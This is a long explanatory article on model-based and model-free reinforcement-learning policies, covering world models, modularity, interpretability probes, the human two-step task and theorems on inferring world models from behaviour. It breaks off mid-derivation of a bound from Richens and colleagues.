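# Model-based and model-free policies, and whether a policy can be divided into modules

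## Policies, world models and modules: the terms

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The agent can be a rat in a maze, a chess program, a language model or a robot arm. Psychologists and computer scientists call a policy model-based if it predicts where each available action would lead and compares the predictions to choose one. They call it model-free if it acts on preferences learned from experience, without predicting anything at the moment of choice.

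A related question is whether a policy can be divided into modules. An engineer who builds a chess program from a move predictor, a position evaluator and a search procedure can test each one alone, and can replace the evaluator without changing the rest. A single trained neural network is not visibly divided this way, although it may have modules inside. Whether it does affects how well people can explain its choices, and whether they can change its goal without damaging its other abilities.

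Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards.

### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) defines by a few components. A state s describes the agent's situation, such as the position of every piece on a chessboard. An action a is a move available to the agent in that state. A transition function gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to the next state s′. A reward function assigns a number r to each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.6 now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

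A policy, written π, maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. Some policies also take a goal as input. Real agents seldom see the whole state. A robot's camera, for example, shows only one side of a room at a time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a policy that reacts only to the latest observation then does worse than it could. A common remedy is a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries a summary of earlier observations from one step to the next.

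A world model, or transition model, is anything that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It may be a learned network, a table of past outcomes, or the programmed rules of chess. Moerland and colleagues characterise a model by "reversible access", meaning that the agent can try an action in the model, return to where it was, and try another, which the real world does not allow. To help the agent choose actions, the model must usually predict reward as well, but that adds only one number to the prediction.

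A value function estimates the total discounted future reward an agent can expect. V(s) is the estimate for a state, and Q(s, a) is the estimate for taking a particular action in that state. An agent that has Q can choose the action with the highest Q value without a world model, whereas an agent that has only V must also predict which state each action leads to.

The Bellman equation ties these values together. In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings now, plus the discounted value of the best action in whatever state comes next. In symbols:

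Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, E averages over the possible next states s′ according to their probabilities, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) among the actions available in s. This equation describes the best possible policy. For any other policy, an average over that policy's next actions replaces the maximum.

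An agent with a world model can work out the right-hand side by calculation. An agent without one can learn from experience instead, by a method called Q-learning. It acts, observes the reward and the next state, and moves its stored value a little towards what it has just seen:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the move. Nothing in the rule predicts s′, because the environment supplies it.

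### How a policy learned and how it decides

The labels "model-based" and "model-free" conflate how a policy was trained with how an agent makes decisions. In training, a model-based policy learns with the help of a part that predicts the world, while a model-free policy learns only by adjusting itself to the rewards it experiences. In decision-making, a model-based agent predicts and compares consequences when it chooses, while a model-free agent acts from what it has stored. The two distinctions are independent, and all four combinations exist.

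| | Acts from stored values or preferences | Acts by predicting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without a world model | Q-learning | A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban |
| Trained with a world model | Dyna-Q, Dreamer | MuZero |

In Dyna-Q, the agent uses a model to train its policy but not to choose its actions. *Model-Based RL*, a set of McGill University lecture slides based partly on Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, describes the algorithm. After each real step, the agent updates its action values (Q) from what happened and records the outcome in its model. It then picks n remembered situations at random, looks up in the model what followed, and applies the same Q update to these simulated steps. In a maze with 47 squares, agents with more simulated steps improved much faster, and the agent with none was by far the slowest. When choosing an action, the agent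 takes the one with the largest stored Q, apart from occasional random moves to explore.

Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from images, applies the same idea with neural networks. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes the second version, in which an actor network proposes actions and a critic network estimates future reward. Both learn entirely from sequences that the world model generates, and a single graphics processor can run 2,500 of these sequences at once. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts this approach with planning at each step. It also reports that DreamerV3, the third version, was the first reinforcement learning algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Collecting diamonds takes many preparatory steps, and DreamerV3 does it without planning at each one, so success on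 a long task is poor evidence that an agent looks ahead while it acts.

Murphy recounts that PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, also learned a world model from images, but used it to search over action sequences before acting. An inspector who found the world model in either system would still not know how that system decides. During play, Dreamer uses its model to keep a running summary of what the agent has observed, which the actor takes as input, but it does not run the model forward to compare futures.

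MuZero, a game-playing program, searches through a learned model before each move. The Sokoban network is the more surprising case, because it came to plan although its training gave it no model. Whether this is possible depends on how planning is defined. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that researchers usually reserve the term "decision-time planning" for agents that consult an explicit world model. The paper drops this requirement, which would rule out the Sokoban network without any examination of its internals.

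The literature defines planning and model-based reinforcement learning in different ways. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates decision-time planning, which uses the model to improve behaviour during interaction with the environment, from background planning, which uses it to improve the agent between interactions. Sutton and Barto count both as planning. In a narrower sense, planning means forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences and acting on the result. Dyna-Q and Dreamer do not plan in this sense when they act. Their policies are amortised, which means they store the results of earlier learning or search and produce an action without a new search. Moerland and colleagues call a method model-based reinforcement learning if it uses a model and also stores a policy or value function for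 the whole problem. This definition includes Dyna but excludes a program that only searches over a learned model without storing such a policy or value function.

Neither decision-time planning nor background planning is better in general. In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) found that decision-time planning did worse than background planning in their classical versions, but did as well or better in their modern versions, including when the agent had to transfer what it had learned to a new task.

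### Two rooms and a missing reward

A small example shows how the two ways of deciding differ. An agent stands at a junction. Left leads to room A, where it has always found a reward of 10, and right leads to room B, where it has always found 6. Each trial ends in the room, so discounting has no effect. After enough trials, both a model-free and a model-based agent turn left. The model-free agent stores two numbers, 10 for turning left and 6 for turning right. The model-based agent stores four facts: left leads to A, right leads to B, A gives 10, and B gives 6.

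An experimenter then places each agent directly in room A, where there is no longer a reward. The model-based agent changes one fact in its model, setting the reward in A to 0. Back at the junction, it predicts a reward of 0 for Left and 6 for Right, so it immediately turns right, even though every left turn it has made was rewarded.

The model-free agent turns left again. It did not choose Left on its way into the empty room, so the update rule had nothing to work on, and the stored value of Left is still 10. Only a real left turn can lower it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 0, the rule reduces to

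Q ← Q + 0.1 (0 − Q) = 0.9 Q

Each visit therefore reduces the value by a tenth, from 10 to 9, then to 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.90. After five visits it is below 6, so the agent turns right on the sixth trial.

The figure of five depends on the numbers chosen. With a learning rate of 1, one visit would be enough. But at any learning rate, the model-free agent has to actually turn left at least once before its stored value changes, while the model-based agent can adjust without doing so.

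However, the model must store reward in the right place. The simplest form of Dyna-Q records the next state and the reward for each state and action. After the visit to the empty room, its entry for turning left at the junction would still be "room A, 10", and an agent that planned with this entry would go left too. If the model instead attaches rewards to rooms, a Dyna agent could make five simulated left turns while it waited, lower its stored value for turning left to 5.90, and turn right on the next real trial. An observer who saw this immediate change of behaviour might well conclude, wrongly, that the agent had looked ahead at the junction.

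Psychologists run experiments of this form on animals. In a study published in 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then withdrew the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and injected one group with a drug that causes nausea until those rats refused to eat the pellets. When the lever came back, disconnected from the dispenser, the injected rats pressed it less from the start, though pressing had never made them sick. A year later, Adams found that the same treatment sharply reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses but had little effect on rats that had made 500. Many psychologists, though not all, think the less practised rats were planning. On this reading, repetition alone can move an animal from the model-based pattern to the model-free one.

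### What makes a part a module

Any decision involves several roles: representing the state, predicting, valuing, proposing actions and choosing among them. These roles can be described separately, but it is a stronger claim that a particular policy has a separate module for one of them. Passing four tests would justify that claim.

1. The part performs a role that an investigator can identify.
2. An intervention on the part, meaning a deliberate change to its activity or weights, alters that role and little else.
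3. An engineer can swap the part for another, or reuse it in a different system.
4. The part affects the rest through a narrow interface, passing on a few quantities rather than everything it contains.

The model-based agent at the junction has a list of the reward in each room, and this list passes all four tests. Its role is to assign values to the rooms. Changing the entry for A from 10 to 0 reverses the agent's choice but doesn't change its prediction that Left leads to A. An engineer can replace the list so that the agent uses the same knowledge of the corridors to pursue a new goal, which is called retargeting. The list gives the rest of the agent one number per room.

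The model-free agent's stored values are not modules. The value of 10 for turning left combines information about where Left leads and what is there. That number would have to change if a builder rerouted the corridor or if somebody emptied the room, and nobody could tell from the number which had happened. The value is a multi-role component, meaning that it performs two or more roles at once, so changing it for one role changes it for the others.

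The idea that a system can have parts in this sense that are not wholly separate comes from the economist and artificial intelligence pioneer Herbert Simon. Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, credits Simon's 1962 paper "The Architecture of Complexity" with bringing together complexity, hierarchy, modularity and what Simon called near-decomposability. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and poorly insulating partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, it is even within each room but still differs between rooms, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperatures from then on. After several days, the whole building has reached one temperature.

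In a nearly decomposable system, each part behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the other parts only in aggregate in the long run, as a room's temperature depends on the average temperature of its neighbours. Simon made this exact by writing the heat flows between cubicles as a matrix and requiring every flow between cubicles in different rooms to fall below some small number. The larger that number, the more systems qualify. Modularity in policies is also a matter of degree, so anyone who calls part of a policy a module ought to state how much spillover they allow.

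The separation also depends on the time scale. DreamerV2's world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn, so their errors cannot distort its predictions. Over the whole of training, the separation is weaker because the actor's behaviour determines which experiences the agent collects for the world model to learn from.

Another of Simon's examples shows why an investigator would hope to find modules. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar who must get all ten right at once can expect to try fifty billion billion combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can work on one dial at a time and expect to need about five hundred trials. Finding out why a policy went wrong is likewise much faster if its parts can be checked one at a time.

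Claims about modules can rest on a system's design, its behaviour or its internal workings. A designer may have built the modules in, for example by connecting a world model to a planner. Everyone then knows where each part is, but they know less about what it does, since a part may learn to do more than its name suggests. An experimenter may instead infer modules from behaviour. For example, the rats' sudden loss of interest in the lever suggests that they know separately what the lever delivers and what the pellets are worth. However, a different mechanism could produce the same behaviour. Or a researcher may look for modules inside a trained network that nobody divided in advance, which requires special tools.

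### Looking inside a trained network

The simplest of these tools is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a given quantity from a network's internal activity. For a network that plays a board game, the quantity might be whether a certain square is occupied. Most probes are linear, meaning they only compute a weighted sum of the activity. If a linear probe correctly predicts whether the square is occupied in games it wasn't trained on, the activity contains that information in a form that is easy to extract.

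In ablation, a researcher removes part of a network, usually by setting its activity to zero or to its average, and records which abilities suffer. If the network still tracks the board but stops preferring good moves, the part contributed to valuing or choosing moves. But the part's activity may never have been zero during training, so setting it to zero can disrupt abilities the part doesn't normally support. Other parts may also take over its function and hide the loss.

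Activation patching copies activity from one run of a network into another. For example, two mazes might be identical except that the reward is in room A in the first and room B in the second. A researcher runs the network on the first maze and saves its activity, then runs it on the second and overwrites the activity at one location in the network with the saved copy. If the network now heads for room A, that location carries information about where the reward is, and later computation uses it. Repeating this at many locations shows where the information travels in the network.

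Ablation and patching change the network and measure the effect. A probe only reads the network's activity, so a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information it finds. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the plainest reason, which is that the information may be in one part of the activity while all later computation uses another. Networks also have so many internal dimensions that some weighted sum will often match a simple fact about the world by chance. The information may also have been in the input already. Counts of which words occur near each other contain rough linear patterns for geography and social relations, so finding geography inside a language model with a probe does not by itself show that the model computed it. One check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights.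 If that probe also succeeds, the result cannot be attributed to the network's training.

Li and colleagues propose a definition that addresses these worries. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a real living room, a camera turns it into input, and a network turns the input into motor commands. The candidate world model is the robot's position on a simple floor plan. The network contains this model if a simple function of its internal activity gives the same position as mapping the real room directly onto the plan. The function must be simple because a sufficiently elaborate one could extract almost anything, which would make the definition empty.

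Three further conditions rule out trivial cases. The model is learned if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the camera image. It is emergent if no equally simple function could compute it from the motor commands, because otherwise the task would have required the network to represent it. It is causal if its state determines some varying aspect of what the network does, such as the direction of travel. As an example of the causal condition, Li and colleagues cite a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron is a causal model of only one aspect of the output, because it does not determine the next character.

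The definition depends on how a program works, not on how well it performs. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, but Li and colleagues see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. They also allow for programs that combine a model with simpler rules. A network trained on the board game Othello, for example, represents the board, but later studies found that it also relies on various brittle rules of thumb.

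This definition covers only states and leaves the effects of actions to future work. A network's representation of the floor plan could meet every condition even if the network couldn't compute where a left turn would take the vacuum cleaner. A world model fit for planning must also predict the effects of actions. To show that a network does this, a researcher would have to find the predicted position inside the network before the vacuum cleaner moves, change it, and see the vacuum cleaner choose a different action.

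## People choosing in the two-step task: separating habit from planning

Devaluation experiments, such as those of Adams and Dickinson, test whether an animal keeps working for an outcome it no longer wants. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a version with two levers that deliver pellets of different flavours. After the experimenter spoils one flavour by pairing it with illness, a rat that foresees what each lever brings should avoid the lever for that flavour, while a rat that acts on stored preferences should press both about equally. The second lever is a control, because a rat that had only lost its appetite would press both less.

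Each devaluation gives the experimenter only one test. Researchers who want to compare choices with brain activity need many informative decisions from the same subject. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task for people that supplies them.

### A reward after a rare transition

Each trial of the two-step task consists of two choices. Participants first choose between two Tibetan characters, A and B, which mean nothing to them. Choosing A leads to state a 70% of the time and to state b the other 30%. For B the percentages are reversed. Each state has its own screen colour and its own pair of characters, from which the participant chooses one. Each of these four characters has its own chance of paying out money, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning which is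 best. The experimenters told them that the chances of a payout would drift but the transition probabilities would stay fixed. They also told them that each first choice led mainly to one state, but not which one.

Trials in which a reward follows a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose every option has a stored value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. Someone chooses A, lands unexpectedly in b, picks an option there and wins, which counts as a reward of 1. A model-free learner credits the choices that preceded the reward. Its value for A rises to 0.75 while B stays at 0.5, so it tends to choose A again. A model-based learner raises the value of the winning option in b to 0.75, and then works out the value of each first choice from where it usually leads:

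Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Q(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It tends to switch to B because B is the usual way back to b. The same reasoning gives a prediction for each kind of trial.

| What happened on the last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats the first choice | Repeats it |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats it | Switches |
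| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats it |

Both learners choose partly at random, so these are only tendencies. In statistical terms, the model-free learner shows an effect of reward, and the model-based learner shows an interaction between reward and transition.

People might do both, so Daw and colleagues also fitted a hybrid in which two learners run side by side. A weight w, between 0 and 1, mixes the values they give to the first choices:

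Q = w · Q(model-based) + (1 − w) · Q(model-free)

At w = 0 the person is purely model-free, and at w = 1 purely model-based. With w = 0.39 in the example above, A would lead B by 0.11 after the rare transition, and by 0.19 if the same reward had followed a common one. For a purely model-free learner, A would lead by 0.25 in both cases. So someone who mostly repeats rewarded choices can still show some planning by repeating them less often after rare transitions than after common ones.

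The model-free half of the hybrid has another setting, λ, which controls how the final reward updates the value of the first choice. At λ = 1, the reward updates that value directly, as in the example. At λ = 0, the value moves towards the stored value of the option chosen at the second step, so the reward affects it only on later trials.

### Seventeen people in a brain scanner

Seventeen adults completed 201 trials each while Daw and colleagues scanned their brains. Across the group, both the reward effect and the interaction were statistically reliable. Fourteen people showed a clear reward effect, ten showed a clear interaction, and seven showed both. The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the group fell between 0.29 and 0.59. Daw and colleagues also compared the full hybrid with simpler versions, and estimated that the hybrid best described 48% of people and the purely model-free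 learner 18%.

The scans gave evidence about whether the two learners are separate in the brain. A prediction error is the difference between what a learner expected and what it got, which is the term in square brackets in the Q-learning rule. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region that receives dopamine, rises and falls with prediction errors. In the standard account, this signal came from a model-free system. If that system were separate from the model-based one, the signal should not depend on the transition probabilities, even in people whose choices did.

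To check, Daw and colleagues computed the prediction errors a model-free learner would make on each trial, and the difference between those and a model-based learner's errors. A purely model-free signal should be unrelated to this difference. But the difference helped explain activity in the ventral striatum, more strongly in people whose choices were more model-based. Daw and colleagues took this as evidence against a separate model-free learner. They suggested that a model-based critic may train a model-free actor, which would learn the actions chosen by planning and later carry them out without planning. This resembles Dyna, except that Dyna trains on simulated experience.

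Scanners measure blood oxygen, which reflects several kinds of neural activity, so the two components of the signal could have had different origins. The finding is also disputed, because later analyses that corrected flaws in how earlier studies had separated the two signals found no model-free prediction errors in the ventral striatum. Recordings from single neurons avoid the ambiguity of blood oxygen. Miranda and colleagues made such recordings in monkeys for *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, and the journal eLife judged that they had convincing evidence that different brain areas have different roles in representing the variables involved. This does not show that there are two complete systems, since one area could supply a quantity that both kinds of decision need.

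### Habits that imitate planning

Akam and colleagues asked whether an agent could produce the model-based pattern without looking ahead. They simulated several kinds of agent for 100,000 trials each, and first found that planning gives almost no advantage in the original task. With the best settings, a planner won on 55.7% of trials and a model-free learner on 55.8%, against 50% for an agent choosing at random. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) reached the same conclusion about this task. A participant with a low w may therefore be able to plan but have no reason to.

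People will follow a complicated strategy for little gain, but animals often settle for pressing the same lever every time. Researchers adapting the task for animals therefore make good choices earn more reward. Akam and colleagues studied a version in which common transitions occurred 80% of the time and each second state offered a single action. The reward probability was 80% in one second state and 20% in the other, and the two swapped every 50 trials. In this version, the planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

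With this change, however, the purely model-free learner also showed the interaction that was supposed to identify planning. The cause was the learner's existing preference at the start of a trial. A learner that strongly prefers A has usually been rewarded for choosing it, so A is probably the correct choice at that moment. Correct choices lead more often to rewards after common transitions and to misses after rare ones. After those trials the learner tends to repeat A, mostly because its preference was already strong. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the last choice was correct removed the false sign of planning, which was tiny in the original task. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, likewise showed that small changes in design can make purely model-free agents look model-based.

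Two further strategies are harder to exclude. In one, which Akam and colleagues called "reward-as-cue", the agent treats the last outcome as a signal for its next choice. It chooses A after a win in a or a miss in b, and B after a win in b or a miss in a. Model-free training can teach it these four rules, after which it has nothing left to learn. Its choices match the right-hand column of the table, yet it never predicts where A or B leads. A longer record of choices can distinguish it from a planner, because only the last trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's choices reflect many earlier ones.

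The "latent-state" agent also remembers earlier trials. It assumes that one of the two states is currently the good one and keeps estimating which. Suppose it starts undecided and wins in state a. A win there is four times as likely if a is the good state (80% against 20%), so its confidence in a rises to 80%. A second win raises it to about 94%, and a miss after that would bring it back to 80%. The agent also allows for a small chance that the states have swapped, which lowers these figures slightly. It then follows a fixed rule of choosing A if a is good. Its choices closely resemble a planner's and earn about as much.

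Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart in very large simulated data sets by checking which model fitted better, but they warned that real experiments are much smaller. They doubted that such habits explain most of the human results, since people usually do only about 200 trials and are told the task's structure beforehand. Such habits are more plausible after extended practice. A distracting second task normally reduces model-based choice, but after substantial training people's apparently model-based choices persisted despite the distraction, as one would expect if a fixed rule had replaced planning.

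One remedy is to change the transitions as well as the rewards. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. Once A leads mainly to b, an agent following the rule "after a win in a, choose A" usually ends up in b instead of a, while a planner that keeps track of the transitions can adjust.

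### Planning with the wrong model

Planning can also be mistaken for habit. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argued in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that much apparently model-free behaviour comes from people who plan with a mistaken idea of the task. They recount in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that they had set out to study habits and found that reward sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, in ways neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that their participants had misunderstood the task, and replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave the transitions a physical cause. In one version, participants played musicians who travelled by magic carpet to perform for genies on two mountains. With the story instructions, the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

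A planner who is mistaken about the task could look habitual. Suppose a participant believes that one of the first two characters is unlucky and lowers the chance of winning wherever it leads. She chooses A, arrives in b by a rare transition, and wins. She takes the win as evidence that A is not the unlucky one, so she chooses A again. An analyst who assumes she knows the true structure will count that choice as model-free, even though she reasoned about consequences. A lower w may therefore reflect a poorer understanding of the instructions.

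In *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions*, Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023) repeated the experiment with more people. The story strengthened the model-based component, as Feher da Silva and Hare had found, but an effect of reward remained. Leaving out participants who failed questions about the task made no meaningful difference. The reward effect was larger in a second group, for whom the options always appeared in the same places on the screen, so people could link each picture to one hand movement. Habit learning would explain this difference, whereas misunderstanding alone would not. The two experiments show that instructions matter a great deal, but the stronger claim that good instructions leave no model-free influence has not held up.

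Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) compared people's choices before and after telling them how the task worked, and found that explicit knowledge of its structure was a main determinant of model-based choice. But Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found signs in people's mouse movements that they knew a task's structure, although their choices did not reflect it. A low w is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks a world model.

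### Two systems or several shared parts

Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, object to treating "model-based" and "model-free" as the basic units of decision-making. Planning involves representing the situation, knowing where actions lead and what outcomes are worth, searching for a path, and acting on the result. If a drug or a distraction lowers w, it could have disrupted any of these steps. A rat that keeps pressing for a spoiled pellet may have a habit, but it may also have failed to update its goal or planned badly.

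Some of these parts may also serve both kinds of decision. Both need a way to assign a value to a slice of apple and a rule for when to explore and when to take the option that looks best. In the hybrid model's equations in Kool and colleagues (2017), for example, the planner computes the values of A and B from second-stage values that the model-free learner has stored. Because the two learners share this component, a good fit to the hybrid model can hardly show that they are separate modules.

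Collins and Cockburn also point out that researchers have had trouble linking habits in devaluation tasks to model-free choice in the two-step task, although people who are more goal-directed in the first tend to be more model-based in the second. *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* (2025), a review, confirms the correlation between goal-directed and model-based behavior. The result of Luna and colleagues could partly explain the trouble with habits, since the usual version of the two-step task moves the options around the screen and may prevent habits from forming.

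Lesion studies provide better evidence for two systems than any fit to choices does, because damage is an intervention and tests separation directly. Daw and colleagues note that in animals, each system seems to work fairly independently after damage to brain areas associated with the other. Yet Collins and Cockburn's argument applies here too. If a rat with a damaged area stops responding to devaluation, planning depends on something in that area, but the area may supply only one part of what planning requires. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) offers a theoretical alternative to two unrelated designs. It derives both patterns of behaviour from a single principle of compression and simulates them on the two-step task.

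The mixture is still the usual description of the data. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) fitted it to people with alcohol use disorder and found an average weight of 0.63 on model-based choice. The researchers also simulated people with known weights and estimated those weights from the simulated choices. The estimates correlated with the true weights at 0.82. This is a useful check on the estimation, but because every simulated person was a hybrid of this kind, it would not reveal whether a real person was instead a latent-state agent or a planner with a muddled model. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the hybrid as a baseline for judging new models of the task.

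Kastner, Yokota and colleagues (2026), in *The choice-wide behavioral association study*, tried to avoid the assumption. They warn that the best-fitting of several models can still misdescribe behaviour. Their method counts every short sequence of choices in a data set and tests which sequences go with a trait, correcting for the many comparisons. In existing two-step data, people with more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts more often showed the sequence of winning after one first choice and then switching to the other. The correlation was only 0.12, but the method found it without first assigning anyone a w.

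### Storing where things lead

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, falls between stored values and planning. The agent stores a prediction of which states it will visit and, separately, the reward in each state. It multiplies the two to get a value:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the number of visits the agent expects to make to state s′ if it starts in s and follows its present policy, with later visits counting for less. R(s′) is the reward in s′, and Σ adds up the products over all states. As *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* explains, the agent can learn M by a model-free method. After each step from s to a next state n, it nudges its predictions:

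M(s, s′) ← M(s, s′) + α [ 1(s = s′) + γ M(n, s′) − M(s, s′) ]

Here 1(s = s′) is 1 if s′ is the current state and 0 otherwise. The rule has the same form as the value update, with visits in place of rewards.

If a reward changes, the agent only has to change one entry in R, and every value that depends on it changes at once. In this respect R is a module, like the model-based agent's list of rewards in the two-room example. M is a multi-role component, because each entry combines where actions lead with what the agent usually does. When a path changes, the agent must revise M for all the states that lead to it, normally by travelling through them again.

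*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* shows how stored predictions of future states can produce choices that seem model-based. The original two-step task cannot rule this out because its transition probabilities never change. An agent could store the fact that B leads to b 70% of the time and favour B as soon as the reward in b rises, without simulating anything.

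Momennejad and colleagues (2017) therefore changed rewards and transitions separately. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment of this design. Participants first learn two sequences of pictures, numbered here 1 → 3 → 5 and 2 → 4 → 6. Suppose the first ends in a reward of 10 and the second in a reward of 1, so that everyone prefers to start at picture 1. Participants then see only the later parts of the sequences. In one condition the rewards swap, so that picture 5 now brings a reward of 1 and picture 6 a reward of 10. In the other, the rewards stay the same but the transitions change, so that picture 3 leads to 6 and picture 4 leads to 5. Starting at picture 2 is now better in both conditions. Finally, participants choose a starting picture without having seen pictures 1 and 2 again.

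| How the agent decides | After the rewards swap | After the paths cross |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Still starts at 1 | Still starts at 1 |
| Successor representation | Starts at 2 | Still starts at 1 |
| Planning with a transition model | Starts at 2 | Starts at 2 |

The successor representation fails in the second condition because its entry for picture 1 still predicts a visit to picture 5. People adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed paths. A pure planner should adjust equally well to both, and an agent with only stored values should adjust to neither. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* quotes Momennejad and colleagues, who call the result a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". The result does not exclude planning, since a person could sometimes plan and at other times rely on stored predictions.

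### A recurrent network that learned to learn

In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed that part of the prefrontal cortex works like a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning. Their earlier paper, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), described the method and an early test on the two-step task. The network receives its previous action and reward along with its current observation. A model-free algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many episodes, in which the rewards vary but the task's structure stays the same.

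The experimenters then fixed the weights. An ordinary Q-learner would stop learning at this point, because it learns only by updating its stored values. The recurrent network kept adapting to new rewards, because its activity still changed with each outcome. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes this as a fast learning procedure that runs in the network's activity and results from the slow training of the weights. The same review reports a similar division in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. There, learning across sessions depended on changes in the connections between neurons, while learning within a session depended on recurrent activity.

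The trained network showed the interaction between reward and transition on the two-step task. Its behaviour was model-based by the usual standard in neuroscience, although its training had been entirely model-free.

It is less certain whether the network planned, and *Learning to reinforcement learn* allows for other interpretations. A network trained for a long time on a task with a fixed structure has ample opportunity to learn the latent-state strategy, and recurrent activity is well suited to carrying the running estimate this strategy needs. The network may have chosen B because it predicted that B would lead to b, or it may have learned to choose B whenever b had recently led to reward. Its choices look much the same either way when the transitions are fixed. Researchers could swap the transitions during an episode and see whether the network adapts, but a network trained on such swaps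 might also learn a more elaborate fixed rule for them. As with the robot vacuum cleaner, altering a prediction of b inside the network before it chose would be a firmer test.

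## What behaviour reveals about a policy's parts: two theorems

The two-step task shows how hard it is to infer planning from a few hundred choices. An observer would do better if they knew exactly what an agent would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. Could they then work out what the agent knows about the world, or what it wants?

One theorem shows that if an agent is competent at enough different goals, its policy determines an approximate model of its environment. The other shows that a policy alone does not determine the agent's goal, even for an observer who knows the environment perfectly and prefers simple explanations.

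### Older claims that behaviour implies a model

The statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms of rationality acts as if it held beliefs about the world and maximised expected utility given those beliefs. However, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the beliefs need not match the world. An analyst could assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random and has learned nothing.

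In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, according to which anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby counted this policy as the model. But a policy can be deterministic without modelling the environment. A heater that never switches off, for example, takes the same action in every state.

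### Extracting a world model from choices

Richens and colleagues try to recover the true transition probabilities of the environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and does not randomise. The agent receives a goal as input instead of a reward from the environment, and its policy maps the goal and the history so far to an action.

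A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, and its depth is the number of simple goals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, on every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Where the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy yields an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

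|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

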